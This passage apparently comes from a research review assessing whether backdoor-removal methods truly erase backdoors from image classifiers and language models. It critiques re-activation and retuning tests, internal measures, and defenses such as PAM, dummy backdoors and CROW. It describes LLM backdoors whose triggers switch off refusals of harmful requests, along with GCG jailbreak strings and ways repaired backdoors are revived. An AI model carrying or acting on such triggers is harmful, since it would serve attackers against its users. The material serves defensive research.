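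Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that such compensation usually involves no new activity. Some later components always oppose a signal in proportion to its strength, so their opposition disappears when the signal is removed. If a channel contributes +5 and a later one responds with −2, removing the first lowers the score by 3, not 5. They found this proportional response in four language models, and recommend treating a removal as one dose on a scale. Replacing an activation with zero, an average or a value from another input gives different doses, so a null result with one replacement may not hold with the others.

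An intervention can also hide a real effect by pushing activations outside their normal range. Kulumba and colleagues first corrupted the trigger with random noise, which made the model write repeated characters or fragments of code in 6 of 10 test cases. Restoring the activation at the last trigger token in layer 3 then recovered 1% of the effect. When they replaced the trigger with common English words, the same restoration recovered 47%. The noise had disrupted the later attention heads that complete the trigger signal.

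The same problem can create an effect that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example in which adding the average difference between two classes makes the network assign an input to the other class, but only by activating a unit that is inactive on every natural input. Adding a trigger direction to a repaired model's activations could similarly produce the attacker's output through a pathway that the trigger itself cannot activate.

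Measuring how far altered activations are from normal ones does not reliably show whether an intervention worked through a silent pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models and ran 1.4 million interventions. Two common distance measures were poor at identifying the interventions that had succeeded through a planted pathway, and on one task they did worse than guessing in every model. It worked better to limit later units to the range they have in natural runs with the same output and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This method worked well when the pathway pushed individual units out of range, but much less reliably when only the combination of values was unusual.

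For backdoors, the natural runs have to include triggered inputs. A backdoor pathway may be inactive on all clean data, so limiting units to their clean range could suppress it. A researcher who has the trigger can record the units' range on triggered inputs in the repaired model and check whether an intervention's effect persists within that range. If the effect appears only outside it, the later layers can still produce the attacker's output, but the original trigger no longer activates them strongly enough.

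## Checking the measures by trying to restore the backdoor

A repaired model can have a high TAC or BEC even if the backdoor is gone, because of an ordinary reaction to the trigger or similarity inherited from the backdoored model. One way to check these measures is to try to restore the backdoor. If a high score means that the backdoor has survived, it should be easier to restore in repaired models with high scores than in those with low scores. A restoration test measures a change in the model's output, so its result does not depend on a choice of channels, layers or similarity measure.

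Researchers can try to restore the backdoor in two ways. In a re-activation test, they leave the repaired model unchanged and search for a slightly altered trigger that activates the backdoor. In a retuning test, they train the repaired model briefly on a few triggered examples and measure how fast the attack success rate (ASR) rises. Both tests need a clean model for comparison, because a large enough change to the input or the weights can make any classifier give any answer.

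### Altering the trigger

Zhu and colleagues ran the re-activation test on the CIFAR-10 models whose BEC they had measured, which cover seven attacks and six erasure methods. They searched for a single change to the trigger that would work on all images and alter each pixel by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. The white-box search can use the model's weights, while the black-box search can only submit images and read the scores. The table gives ASR averaged over the seven attacks.

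| Erasure method | Original trigger | White-box search | Black-box search |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| i-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |

The white-box search brought most of the repaired models close to the 98% that the original backdoors had reached. i-BAU appears more resistant than the others only because of one attack, Input-Aware, whose trigger differs from image to image. On models repaired with i-BAU, the search reached 22% for Input-Aware and averaged 95% over the other six attacks.

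A low rate in the black-box column is weak evidence that a backdoor is gone, because the search can miss triggers that work. In the model that NAD failed to repair after the LF attack, the original trigger still worked on 75% of images, while the altered trigger from the black-box search worked on 17%.

Zhu and colleagues also tried altered triggers found on other repaired models, and these worked on 70% to 99.5% of images, depending on the erasure method. In these results, the FT-SAM figures for all seven attacks are identical to the white-box figures for i-BAU, so one set must have been copied by mistake. The error is probably in the FT-SAM column, since the black-box search also did badly on the Input-Aware model repaired with i-BAU (20%).

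### The same search on clean models

Taken alone, a rise from 2.09% to 91.48% looks like proof that SAU had left the backdoor in place. But Zhu and colleagues also ran the search on clean models, which have no backdoor to re-activate:

| Model and dataset | White-box, clean | White-box, repaired | Black-box, clean | Black-box, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
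| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |

The successes on clean models are adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause misclassification. Image classifiers are generally vulnerable to them without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the search succeeded on 85.00% of inputs for clean models and 93.92% for repaired ones, so much of the apparent re-activation may be ordinary adversarial vulnerability. With the black-box search, the difference between clean and repaired models was only 3 percentage points.

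Even the 9-point difference is partly an artefact, because the average for repaired models includes the NC and NAD models, many of which still had working backdoors before the search began. The average over the other four methods is 92.2%, and i-BAU's average of 84.77% is slightly below the figure for clean models.

However, CIFAR-10 leaves little room for a difference. If the search already succeeds on 85% of inputs for a clean model, its success rate can be at most 15 points higher for a repaired model, even if the backdoor is fully intact. On Tiny ImageNet, where the search succeeds less often on clean models, the difference is 31 points. This is much better evidence that repaired models are specifically vulnerable, although failed repairs may account for part of that difference too.

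The limit of 0.05 is also arbitrary. Zhu and colleagues found that the search rarely succeeds under very small limits, while its success rate approaches 100% for every repaired model under large ones. It would be more informative to report the smallest limit at which the search succeeds on, for example, half of the images. If that limit were 0.01 for a repaired model and 0.03 for a clean one, it would distinguish the two models even if both had success rates near 100% at 0.05.

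A clean model is also not quite the right control, because erasure might itself make a model easier or harder to fool. Applying the same repair to an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned, then running the search on it, would account for this.

### Is it the old backdoor?

Zhu and colleagues knew of this objection, and their conference slides compare the altered trigger with a general adversarial change, which does not start from the trigger. They report that the altered trigger works inside the model much like the original, while the general change works quite differently. They also found that a search starting from the original trigger reached a high ASR more easily and quickly than one that did not, and that random noise disrupted its result less.

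The similarity in activations is the weakest of these points, because an altered trigger still contains most of the original and would produce similar activations in any case. The speed of the search is better evidence, because it comes from comparing two searches on the same model. But a conspicuous sticker might also be a good starting point for fooling a clean model, so that comparison also needs a clean model as a control.

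Min and colleagues built a control of this kind into their own search. They retuned a repaired model until its backdoor returned, then looked for input changes that would make the repaired model, without retuning, answer as the retuned one did. At first these changes also fooled clean models, so the researchers added a penalty for any change that fooled an exactly purified model.

With the penalty, ASR on repaired models still rose by an average of 66 points, while it stayed low on clean models. The changes also had little effect on images without the trigger. The penalty partly explains the low rate on clean models, because it steers the search away from weaknesses that all such models share. But the search succeeded on repaired models despite the penalty, so they must have another weakness, one that depends on the trigger. This is stronger evidence of a surviving backdoor than the re-activation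 rates of Zhu and colleagues.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) applies a black-box re-activation test to three erasure methods on a set of German traffic signs. SAU resisted best, as it had in the black-box tests of Zhu and colleagues, while FT-SAM and the paper's own pruning method were about equally vulnerable. The paper also reports how many of the altered images each model still classified correctly, and the three methods hardly differed. The search therefore apparently made the SAU model misclassify many images without producing the attacker's class. An ordinary adversarial change might have the same effect, and counting correct answers alongside ASR is an easy way to notice it.

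### Does BEC predict re-activation?

For each attack, Zhu and colleagues correlated the BEC of the repaired models with their ASR under the white-box search. They report a strong correlation "in most cases" and conclude that BEC can indicate how secure a model is.

This result is weaker than it sounds. With six erasure methods, each correlation rests on six models and has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. For four of the seven attacks, one of those six is a model that NC had apparently left unchanged, with a BEC of 1. The search succeeded on 99% to 100% of these unchanged models' images, which is unsurprising, since the original trigger already worked on at least 97%. A correlation that depends on such models shows that BEC can distinguish an unrepaired model from a repaired one, which ASR can also do. It would be more useful to know whether BEC separates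 models whose ASR is already near zero.

Among the methods that did lower ASR, a higher BEC did not consistently go with easier restoration of the backdoor, on average. FST had a high BEC and FT-SAM a relatively low one, but the white-box search did almost equally well on both (96.49% and 95.97%). The black-box search did much better on FT-SAM than on FST, the reverse of what BEC would predict. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to FST's reset final layer. If so, FST's high BEC reflects a trigger detector that the black-box search cannot easily use.

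### Retraining on a few triggered examples

Min and colleagues' retuning test has a much cleaner control. On CIFAR-10, they trained each repaired model for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 images. Depending on the attack, one to ten of these images carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The rest were ordinary images with correct labels, included to preserve clean accuracy.

They kept the number of triggered images this low because the test works only when there are too few for a clean model to start learning the backdoor. With ten BadNets images, for example, a clean model would begin to learn it, and a rise in ASR would no longer indicate that any of the original backdoor had survived.

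The table gives ASR after retuning for ResNet-18 models originally trained with 5% of the images poisoned. SSBA uses a faint trigger that differs from image to image, and LC is a clean-label attack. ANP is a pruning method. Before retuning, every model in the table had an ASR below 6%.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Exactly purified | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
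| ANP | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| FST | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| i-BAU | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |

Across all the settings that Min and colleagues tried, ANP models regained an average ASR of about 82%, and FST models about 85%. Clean models did not exceed 8.1% in any combination of dataset, architecture and attack, and exactly purified models did not exceed 6.3%. These gaps are far larger than those in the re-activation test.

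A repaired model might relearn the backdoor quickly just because its weights descend from those of a backdoored model, whatever the repair did. The exactly purified models rule out this explanation, because they stayed low despite also descending from a backdoored model. However, they ended below the clean model on Blended, which suggests that training on the real trigger left some active resistance, so they are not a neutral baseline. A repaired model with no backdoor left and no such resistance should behave much like the clean one.

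Min and colleagues conclude that every existing method they tested left the backdoor recoverable, but their results contain exceptions. When only 1% of the training images were poisoned, the ANP model for the Blended attack rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still below the clean model's 2.8%. With a ResNet-50, the i-BAU models regained only 18% for BadNets and 24% for LC, while those for Blended and SSBA returned to above 90%.

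### Paths through weight space

To explain why exact purification holds up, Min and colleagues looked at the models that lie between the backdoored model and each repaired one. If W₀ contains all the weights of the backdoored model and W₁ those of the repaired one, the models on the straight line between them are

W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁

The interpolated model is the backdoored model at t = 0 and the repaired one at t = 1. At t = 0.3, each weight is 70% of its backdoored value plus 30% of its repaired value. Min and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) at many points along this line. Accuracy on clean images stayed almost constant, so a change in ASR reflects the backdoor and not general damage to the model.

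For ordinary repairs, ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up somewhat more than half of the mixture. For exactly purified models, ASR was no more than 2% at that point and stayed low until the backdoored model's share passed 80%. Min and colleagues infer that ordinary repairs stop too early, at weights that give a low ASR but lie close to the region where the backdoor works, so a few steps of retuning can restore it. Exact purification moves the model further from that region.

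However, the distance along the line does not show what is left inside the model. In the earlier three-channel example, Repair A weakened the trigger detector and Repair B cut its connection to the output. When each repaired model is mixed with the backdoored one, the attack returns once the backdoored model's share passes 49% for Repair A and 52% for Repair B. These distances are nearly equal, but TAC in the second channel is 0.1 after Repair A and 4.0 after Repair B.

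Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), the erasure method that Min and colleagues derived from this account, is a more direct test of it. PAM fine-tunes the model on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. But it computes the error for a model that it has first moved a fixed distance back towards the backdoored one:

minimise the average of L( f( W + ρ·(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖ ; x ), y )

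Here W is the current set of weights, L is the error on image x with correct label y, and ρ is the length of a step from W towards the model's old weights. The training succeeds only if the model would still classify images correctly after that step.

On the four attacks in the table above, PAM models had an ASR of 2.7% to 8.3% after retuning. Two comparisons suggest that the step backwards is responsible. In the first, Min and colleagues combined the same reconstructed triggers with the training technique behind FT-SAM, which also moves the weights before computing the error, but not towards the backdoored model. The ASR of those models rose back to between 92% and 100% after retuning. In the second, on the Blended attack, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced ASR after retuning from 33% to 0.3%, but also reduced clean accuracy before retuning from 94.0% to 92.0%.

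The evidence for this explanation is more than a correlation, because changing the distance changed the outcome. But Min and colleagues chose ρ separately for different attacks on CIFAR-10, which a defender who does not know the attack could not do. They suggest choosing ρ by how much clean accuracy the defender is willing to lose.

### A replication with more attacks

Zhu, Wei and colleagues repeated the retuning test in 2026 with ten attacks on CIFAR-10, and also ran the query-based search of Min and colleagues. Their averages for ResNet-18 include RNP, another pruning method, BTI-DBF, which reconstructs the trigger, and their own BI-BAU:

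| Erasure method | ASR after repair | After retuning | After query-based search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact purification | 0.44% | 10.04% | 1.47% |
| BI-BAU | 3.91% | 12.48% | 5.75% |
| PAM | 12.86% | 45.18% | 30.72% |
| ANP | 17.07% | 51.35% | 44.99% |
| RNP | 27.22% | 52.98% | 44.84% |
| BTI-DBF | 25.49% | 68.33% | 56.19% |
| SAU | 10.83% | 77.73% | 45.74% |

The results here support Min and colleagues' main finding that most repaired models regain their backdoors and exactly purified ones mostly do not, but the results for individual methods differ. PAM did much worse here, partly because it depends on reconstructing the trigger, which is hard for several of the added attacks. But it also did worse on BadNets, where its ASR after retuning was 58%, compared with 4% in the original study. ANP did better on BadNets, with an ASR of 3.6% here and 100% in the original. Both studies used ResNet-18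 on CIFAR-10, yet they give opposite answers about which of the two methods removes a BadNets backdoor. Retuning has no standard procedure yet, and differences in training settings or in how heavily ANP prunes could easily produce this reversal.

Exact purification also failed once. Refool, an attack that uses reflections as its trigger, returned to 71% after retuning, and this result accounts for most of the method's average of 10%. It seems more likely that fine-tuning on the real trigger left some of the backdoor in place than that a few Refool images can teach it to almost any model, because BI-BAU's model reached only 12% on the same attack. Retuning a clean model on the same images would help settle this. Either way, exact purification is a good best-case comparison but not a guaranteed one.

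BI-BAU is a form of adversarial training. It looks for changes to an image that activate the backdoor in the original model without altering what the image shows, and trains the model to classify the changed images correctly. In a test on four attacks, models treated with plain adversarial training regained 66% on average. Adding only the terms that steer the changes and the weight updates towards the backdoor reduced this to 7%. This agrees with the earlier explanation of why clean data can leave a backdoor intact.

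The method lowered average clean accuracy from 90% to 84%, and to 75% against attacks designed to entangle the backdoor with ordinary features. It was also less reliable on a vision transformer, where BadNets returned to 55% after the same version of BI-BAU.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) extends the test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that gives text answers to questions about images. The paper retunes each repaired model on increasing numbers of poisoned examples, from 10 to 500, and plots ASR at each step. Models repaired by two pruning methods, one of them based on UCLC, regained a high ASR with as few as 50 examples. ASR rose substantially more slowly in models repaired with the paper's own method, which removes selected directions from the weights.

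A curve like this is more informative than a single number because it doesn't require guessing in advance how many examples to use. But the comparison includes only the repaired models and the unrepaired one, with no curve for a clean model. It therefore shows that one repair is more thorough than another, but not whether any backdoor remains after the better one.

### BEC against retuning

Zhu, Wei and colleagues also measured BEC for some of the same methods and attacks, which allows a second check of the coefficient. They used their adjusted version of it, which is 0.12 for a clean model and 0.88 for the backdoored model. IAD is the Input-Aware attack, and ISSBA is another attack whose trigger varies by image.

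| Attack | SAU: BEC | SAU: ASR after retuning | ANP: BEC | ANP: ASR after retuning | BI-BAU: BEC | BI-BAU: ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.17 | 96.9% | 0.62 | 3.6% | 0.15 | 3.6% |
| Blended | 0.12 | 45.2% | 0.59 | 27.5% | 0.12 | 4.3% |
| WaNet | 0.18 | 96.1% | 0.58 | 6.9% | 0.18 | 12.8% |
| Refool | 0.10 | 88.5% | 0.32 | 75.0% | 0.09 | 11.6% |
| IAD | 0.11 | 68.5% | 0.30 | 51.6% | 0.01 | 7.0% |
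| ISSBA | 0.04 | 73.5% | 0.30 | 44.9% | 0.19 | 7.0% |
| Narcissus | 0.10 | 93.8% | 0.68 | 99.3% | 0.03 | 20.9% |

A low BEC is not good evidence that a backdoor has been removed. Zhu, Wei and colleagues present BI-BAU's low BEC as evidence that the method removes the backdoor from the network's deep layers, but SAU's scores are about as low, and its backdoors came back after retuning. For WaNet, both methods score 0.18, but ASR after retuning was 96.1% for SAU and 12.8% for BI-BAU.

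A high BEC is not good evidence of survival either. ANP scores 0.62 on BadNets, well towards the backdoored end, yet that backdoor barely returned. Among ANP's models for the first six attacks, the three with the highest BEC were the hardest to restore. (The seventh, Narcissus, had hardly been repaired at all, with an ASR of 98% before retuning.)

Inherited similarity would explain both sets of scores, because pruning leaves most neurons largely unchanged, while SAU retrains the whole network. Measuring only the last ten convolutional layers may also have missed a surviving trigger detector in SAU's models.

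Clean accuracy for the same method and attack sometimes differs between the study's tables, so the BEC and retuning figures may come from different training runs. This could explain small discrepancies, but it is unlikely to explain differences of 80 or 90 points that recur across attacks.

### What a fast return reveals

The re-activation and retuning tests can disagree because they detect different leftover parts of the backdoor. Repair B disconnects the second channel from the output but leaves its detector in place. No altered trigger can reach the output through that channel, so a re-activation test would miss the detector, but retuning would quickly reconnect it. Repair A leaves the connection intact, so any altered trigger that pushes the channel above 2.2 would bring the attack back. Re-activation can therefore succeed even when TAC is low.

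The tests can give very different results for the same method. SAU resisted the black-box search better than any other method Zhu and colleagues tested, but in the later replication it regained more of its ASR under retuning than any other method.

Retuning gives better evidence of a residue, since clean models almost never learn the backdoor under the same conditions. It shows that the repaired weights retain something that makes this backdoor easier to learn. That could be a trigger detector, an intact connection to the target class, or features in earlier layers that training can use to rebuild the rest. Erasure might also have made the model quicker to learn any new rule. Retuning the same model on an unfamiliar trigger of the same kind would test this. If the model relearns its old trigger in five epochs but doesn't learn the new one in that time, it must have kept something specific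 to the old one.

A slow return is harder to interpret. Adversarial training might make a model slow to learn any trigger, so BI-BAU's results need the same control. The researchers who designed PAM and BI-BAU also had the retuning test in mind, and PAM's weaker results in the replication suggest that resistance under one set of conditions may not carry over to another. A model can also have a dormant backdoor without a failed repair. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024) demonstrates this with backdoors built to appear only after later fine-tuning.

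Internal measurements become more useful once a backdoor has returned, because the researcher can compare TAC values from the backdoored, repaired and retuned models. If the same channels respond to the trigger after retuning as before the repair, training has probably revived the old detector. If different channels respond, the model has more likely built a new one.

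## Measuring the response in language models

Researchers have measured language models' internal responses to triggers mostly while the backdoor still worked. They used the results to compare backdoors or design repairs, then judged the repairs by attack success rate (ASR). So there is little direct evidence on whether a repaired language model still responds internally to its trigger.

### What changes from image classifiers

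A language model computes separate activations for every token, so the researcher has to choose where to read them. The last token of the prompt is a common choice, because the model produces the first word of its answer from the activations there. The researcher can also average over the tokens of the answer, but this mixes the effect of the trigger with the effect of the answer's text. If a backdoored model answers one prompt with an insult and another with a recipe, the activations over those answers would differ in any model given the same two texts, including one with no backdoor.

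Instead of channels, each layer has attention heads and an MLP block, a small network that processes each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream:

h_l = h_{l−1} + a_l + m_l

Here h_l is the stream after layer l, a_l is the output of the heads, and m_l is the output of the MLP block. What a layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. Suppose one head in layer 5 adds 3 along some direction when the trigger is present, and no later layer changes that direction. The TAC of the stream is then 3 from layer 5 to the end, although only one head responded. Measuring a_l and m_l separately shows where the response starts.

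Some triggers also can't be removed without changing the rest of the input. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* uses the style of the Bible or Shakespeare and two unusual sentence structures as triggers, and has other language models rewrite each prompt in that style or structure. Rewriting changes most of the words, which affects clean models too. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) trained clean Llama-2 models to classify film reviews. The models were 96% accurate on reviews with a rare word added, but 79% accurate on reviews rewritten into an unusual sentence structure. A clean reference model is therefore even more important when measuring TAC for such a trigger than for a sticker.

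A language model may also respond to phrases that the attacker never used, so an invented phrase is not always a neutral control. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also set off the backdoors in its experiments, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, a Llama-3.1-8B model whose only trigger was a long random string complied with 33% of harmful requests containing the made-up word "BadMagic", compared with 5% of requests without any trigger.

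Scoring is also harder, because the attacker's goal is a behaviour rather than a class. The backdoors in that study switch off refusals, and any answer without a typical refusal phrase counts as a success. By this measure, the model with the random-string trigger also complied with 86% of harmful requests rewritten in the style of the Bible, although it had never learned that style as a trigger. The rewriting may disguise the request or get past refusals by itself, so a high ASR for a style trigger is not necessarily due to a backdoor.

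### Backdoors with the same aim

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* tests whether different triggers for the same behaviour produce similar responses. For each test, the researchers planted two backdoors in one model, both meant to make it comply with harmful requests. They computed each trigger's TAC vector at every layer and compared the two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

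In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. It varied much more in the early layers. This makes sense if the early layers process the different wordings and the later ones handle the switch from refusing to complying. Consistent with this, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding the trigger moved the activations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. The shared direction may therefore be one the model already uses to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones.

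The similarity suggested a repair for a defender who knows what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. The defender plants a second, "dummy" backdoor with the same aim and a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse when the dummy trigger appears. If the two backdoors use the same mechanisms, this should weaken both. In Llama-3.1-8B, the unknown trigger's attack success rate (ASR) was 83.84% initially, 80.81% after the researchers planted the dummy and 1.01% after they removed it. Across three models and three types of trigger, the final ASR was at most 7.07%.

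The study compares this repair with several others, including two that also work on internal activations. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) trains models to keep their activations similar from one layer to the next. BEEAR searches for a change to one layer's activations that makes the model start a harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. The table gives ASR for Llama-3.1-8B and, for the model with the random-string trigger, helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 10.

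| Repair | Random string | Shakespeare style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84% | 92.93% | 77.78% | 5.30 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58% | 87.88% | 24.24% | 5.40 |
| CROW | 75.76% | 90.91% | 76.77% | 5.16 |
| BEEAR | 8.08% | 58.59% | 16.16% | 1.59 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.01% | 7.07% | 2.02% | 5.44 |

Each figure comes from 99 prompts and a single training run, so 1.01% is one prompt. The dummy method also teaches the model to refuse, but fine-tuning on refusals without any trigger weakened the unknown backdoor much less, so refusal training alone cannot explain the whole effect. The comparison does not include a model trained to refuse prompts containing "BadMagic" without first learning the dummy backdoor. Since "BadMagic" already set off the unknown backdoor a third of the time, that training alone might have weakened it.

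The method worked much less well when the two backdoors had different aims. With a dummy backdoor that made the model begin its answers with an insult, the ASR of the harmful-compliance backdoor fell from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and did not fall in Mistral. The dummy's ASR fell to 2% or less in all three models. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* concludes that backdoors with different aims may share few internal mechanisms, but it does not report the cosine similarity of their TACs, which would have been evidence for or against this explanation.

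The study measured only ASR and helpfulness after removal, not TAC. The unknown trigger may no longer change the activations, or the model may have learned to refuse even though they still change. Recomputing the TAC vector in the repaired model would help distinguish these cases, provided the researcher compares its length as well as its direction, because cosine similarity, like CKA, does not measure size.

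### Whether similar outputs explain the similarity

The activations at the last token partly reflect what the model is about to write, so two triggers that lead to similar answers could have similar TACs even if the model detects them in quite different ways. The researchers ran two checks for this.

They first looked for prompts where the two triggers led to clearly different answers. Only 4 of the 99 prompts qualified, and for these 4 the TACs were still similar in the middle and later layers. But in the example they print, one answer describes a script for creating fake accounts and the other is code for it. Both comply with the request, so the similarity could reflect only compliance.

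The other check used GCG, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and searches for a string of text that makes the model comply. On 16 prompts where the backdoor triggers and the GCG string all led to nearly the same answer, the two backdoors' TACs were more similar to each other than either was to the GCG string's. This is better evidence, because the model complied in all three cases.

This comparison is not conclusive because a GCG string can have side effects. Suppose both backdoor triggers and the GCG string move the activations by 3 in a "comply" direction, and the GCG string also moves them by 4 in an unrelated direction. The cosine similarity is then 1 between the two backdoors but only 3/5 = 0.6 between either backdoor and the GCG string, even though the backdoors share nothing except compliance. It would help to subtract the average effect of a scrambled GCG string that fails to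 make the model comply.

The similarity measurements also come from models that learned both backdoors in the same training run, which may have made the backdoors more likely to share internal mechanisms. Training them together can't be the only reason, since removing the dummy backdoor still removed the other one when the researchers planted the dummy later.

### How removing one backdoor affects others

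In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of transfer with a wider range of behaviours. They used two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon. The eight backdoors made a model switch to French or German, write something positive or negative, say its name is Bob or Alice, or write in upper or lower case. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. Gaperon already had language-switching backdoors from its original training, and they planted the others by continuing pretraining for 50 steps.

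They then removed one backdoor at a time, using 20 training steps of 1,024 text sequences each. About 200 of these sequences (1%) contained the trigger followed by normal text. A control run used the same kind of text without triggers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the control run did not lower the backdoors' attack success rate, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain the transfer.

Removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing the Bob backdoor left it nearly unchanged. Most of these effects were mutual, but the Bob and Alice backdoors survived the removal of the other kinds, even though removing Bob or Alice weakened some of the others. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language backdoor removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the model had learned much later.

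All the triggers were odd three-word sequences, so the models may have partly learned to ignore any such sequence. In a small test, the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one.

### The Cross Activation Shift Distance

To explain which removals transfer, Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). It measures how similarly two removals change a model. For each component c, meaning an attention head or MLP block, they first compute how far removal i moves its activation at the last token:

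s_i(c) = average over inputs of δ(h₀(c, x), h_i(c, x))

Here h₀ is the activation in the backdoored model, h_i is the activation after the removal, and δ is a measure of distance, by default 1 minus the cosine similarity. All the inputs contain the trigger of the backdoor under study. The CASD of two removals adds up the differences over all components:

CASD(i, j) = Σ |s_i(c) − s_j(c)|

CASD always compares a removal with the direct removal of the backdoor under study. Suppose the direct removal moves two components by 0.5 and 0.1. Another removal that moves them by 0.4 and 0.1 has a CASD of 0.1, and one that moves them by 0 and 0.3 has a CASD of 0.7.

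Removals with a low CASD usually suppressed the backdoor. For the French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, ASR stayed near 100% early in each removal, and the removals that succeeded ended with a CASD below 300. The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR was 0.91. For the four Llama and Qwen models, the paper reports mean correlations of 0.88 to 0.95.

These means appear too high. For three of the four models, they equal the correlations that the paper's appendix gives for all eight backdoors pooled. Averaging the separate correlations for each backdoor gives 0.66 and 0.92 for the two Llama models and 0.73 and 0.89 for the two Qwen models. The low averages are partly due to backdoors that the smaller models had hardly learned. The choice of δ also matters more than the paper suggests. With Euclidean distance, the average for the larger Qwen model falls from 0.89 to 0.43.

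Counting each step of a removal as a separate data point inflates the correlation further. CASD and ASR both tend to fall during a successful removal, so they would be correlated within that run whatever the cause. The final values are more convincing, since removals that failed to transfer generally ended with a high CASD.

CASD compares only the sizes of the shifts, so it can miss differences in their direction. With Euclidean distance, if one removal raises an activation by 2 and another lowers it by 2, both shifts have size 2 and the CASD is 0. The default cosine distance can also give 0 for opposite shifts. For example, if one removal changes an activation from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and another changes it to (1, −1), both new activations are at 45 degrees to the original. Opposite shifts don't always give 0 with cosine distance, because the new activations can be at different angles to the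 original. Comparing the shift vectors themselves, as *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* does with TACs, would avoid the problem.

CASD compares the repaired and backdoored models' activations on triggered inputs, so it also does not measure the trigger response, which is the difference between the same model's activations with and without the trigger. Suppose an activation is 5 with the trigger and 1 without it in the backdoored model, and 3 and −1 in the repaired one. The removal has lowered the triggered activation by 2, but the trigger response is still 4. Bouger and colleagues used ASR to judge whether each backdoor was gone, although they had the models and triggers needed to measure the response again.

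### CROW and smooth changes between layers

Min, Pham and colleagues used a different signal, which compares each layer's activations with those of the layer before it on the same prompt:

consistency loss = average of 1 − cos(H_l, H_{l−1}) over all tokens and layers

In a backdoored Llama-2-7B, triggered prompts disrupted the similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs, especially in the early and middle layers. A clean model showed little disruption on the same prompts. CROW tries to remove the backdoor, without knowing the trigger, by keeping these outputs similar. It slightly changes the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, in the direction that most reduces this similarity. It then trains the model on 100 clean examples to predict the text correctly and keep the outputs similar despite the change.

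In the original tests on Llama-2-7B with the BadNets trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 65% to 0.5% for a backdoor that produced insults, and from 94.5% to 19.6% for one that produced refusals. Giving the consistency loss slightly more weight brought the ASR of the refusal backdoor below 3%.

However, a model can have a low consistency loss and still respond strongly to the trigger. Suppose the activations at every layer are (10, 0) for a clean prompt and (10, 5) for the same prompt with the trigger. Neighbouring layers are identical in both cases, so the loss is 0, but the trigger response is 5 at every layer. Spreading a change over more layers also lowers the loss. If the trigger turns the activations by 90 degrees in a single layer, that layer adds 1 to the total loss. If it turns them by 3 degrees in each of 30 layers, the activations end up just as far from where they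 started, but those layers add only 0.04 in total.

A layer that changes its input very little can still amplify small differences between inputs, although Min, Pham and colleagues argue that it cannot. For example, the function f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x) never changes its input by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 11, so it can magnify a tiny difference elevenfold. Even if their argument held, it would show only that the trigger response does not grow as it passes through the network, so a response that is large at the start could still be just as large at the end.

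CROW also reduced the success rate of GCG attacks on a clean Llama-2-7B, from 63% to 29% at the highest setting. It may therefore lower a backdoor's ASR partly by making the model less sensitive to unusual inputs in general, which could happen without the trigger response disappearing.

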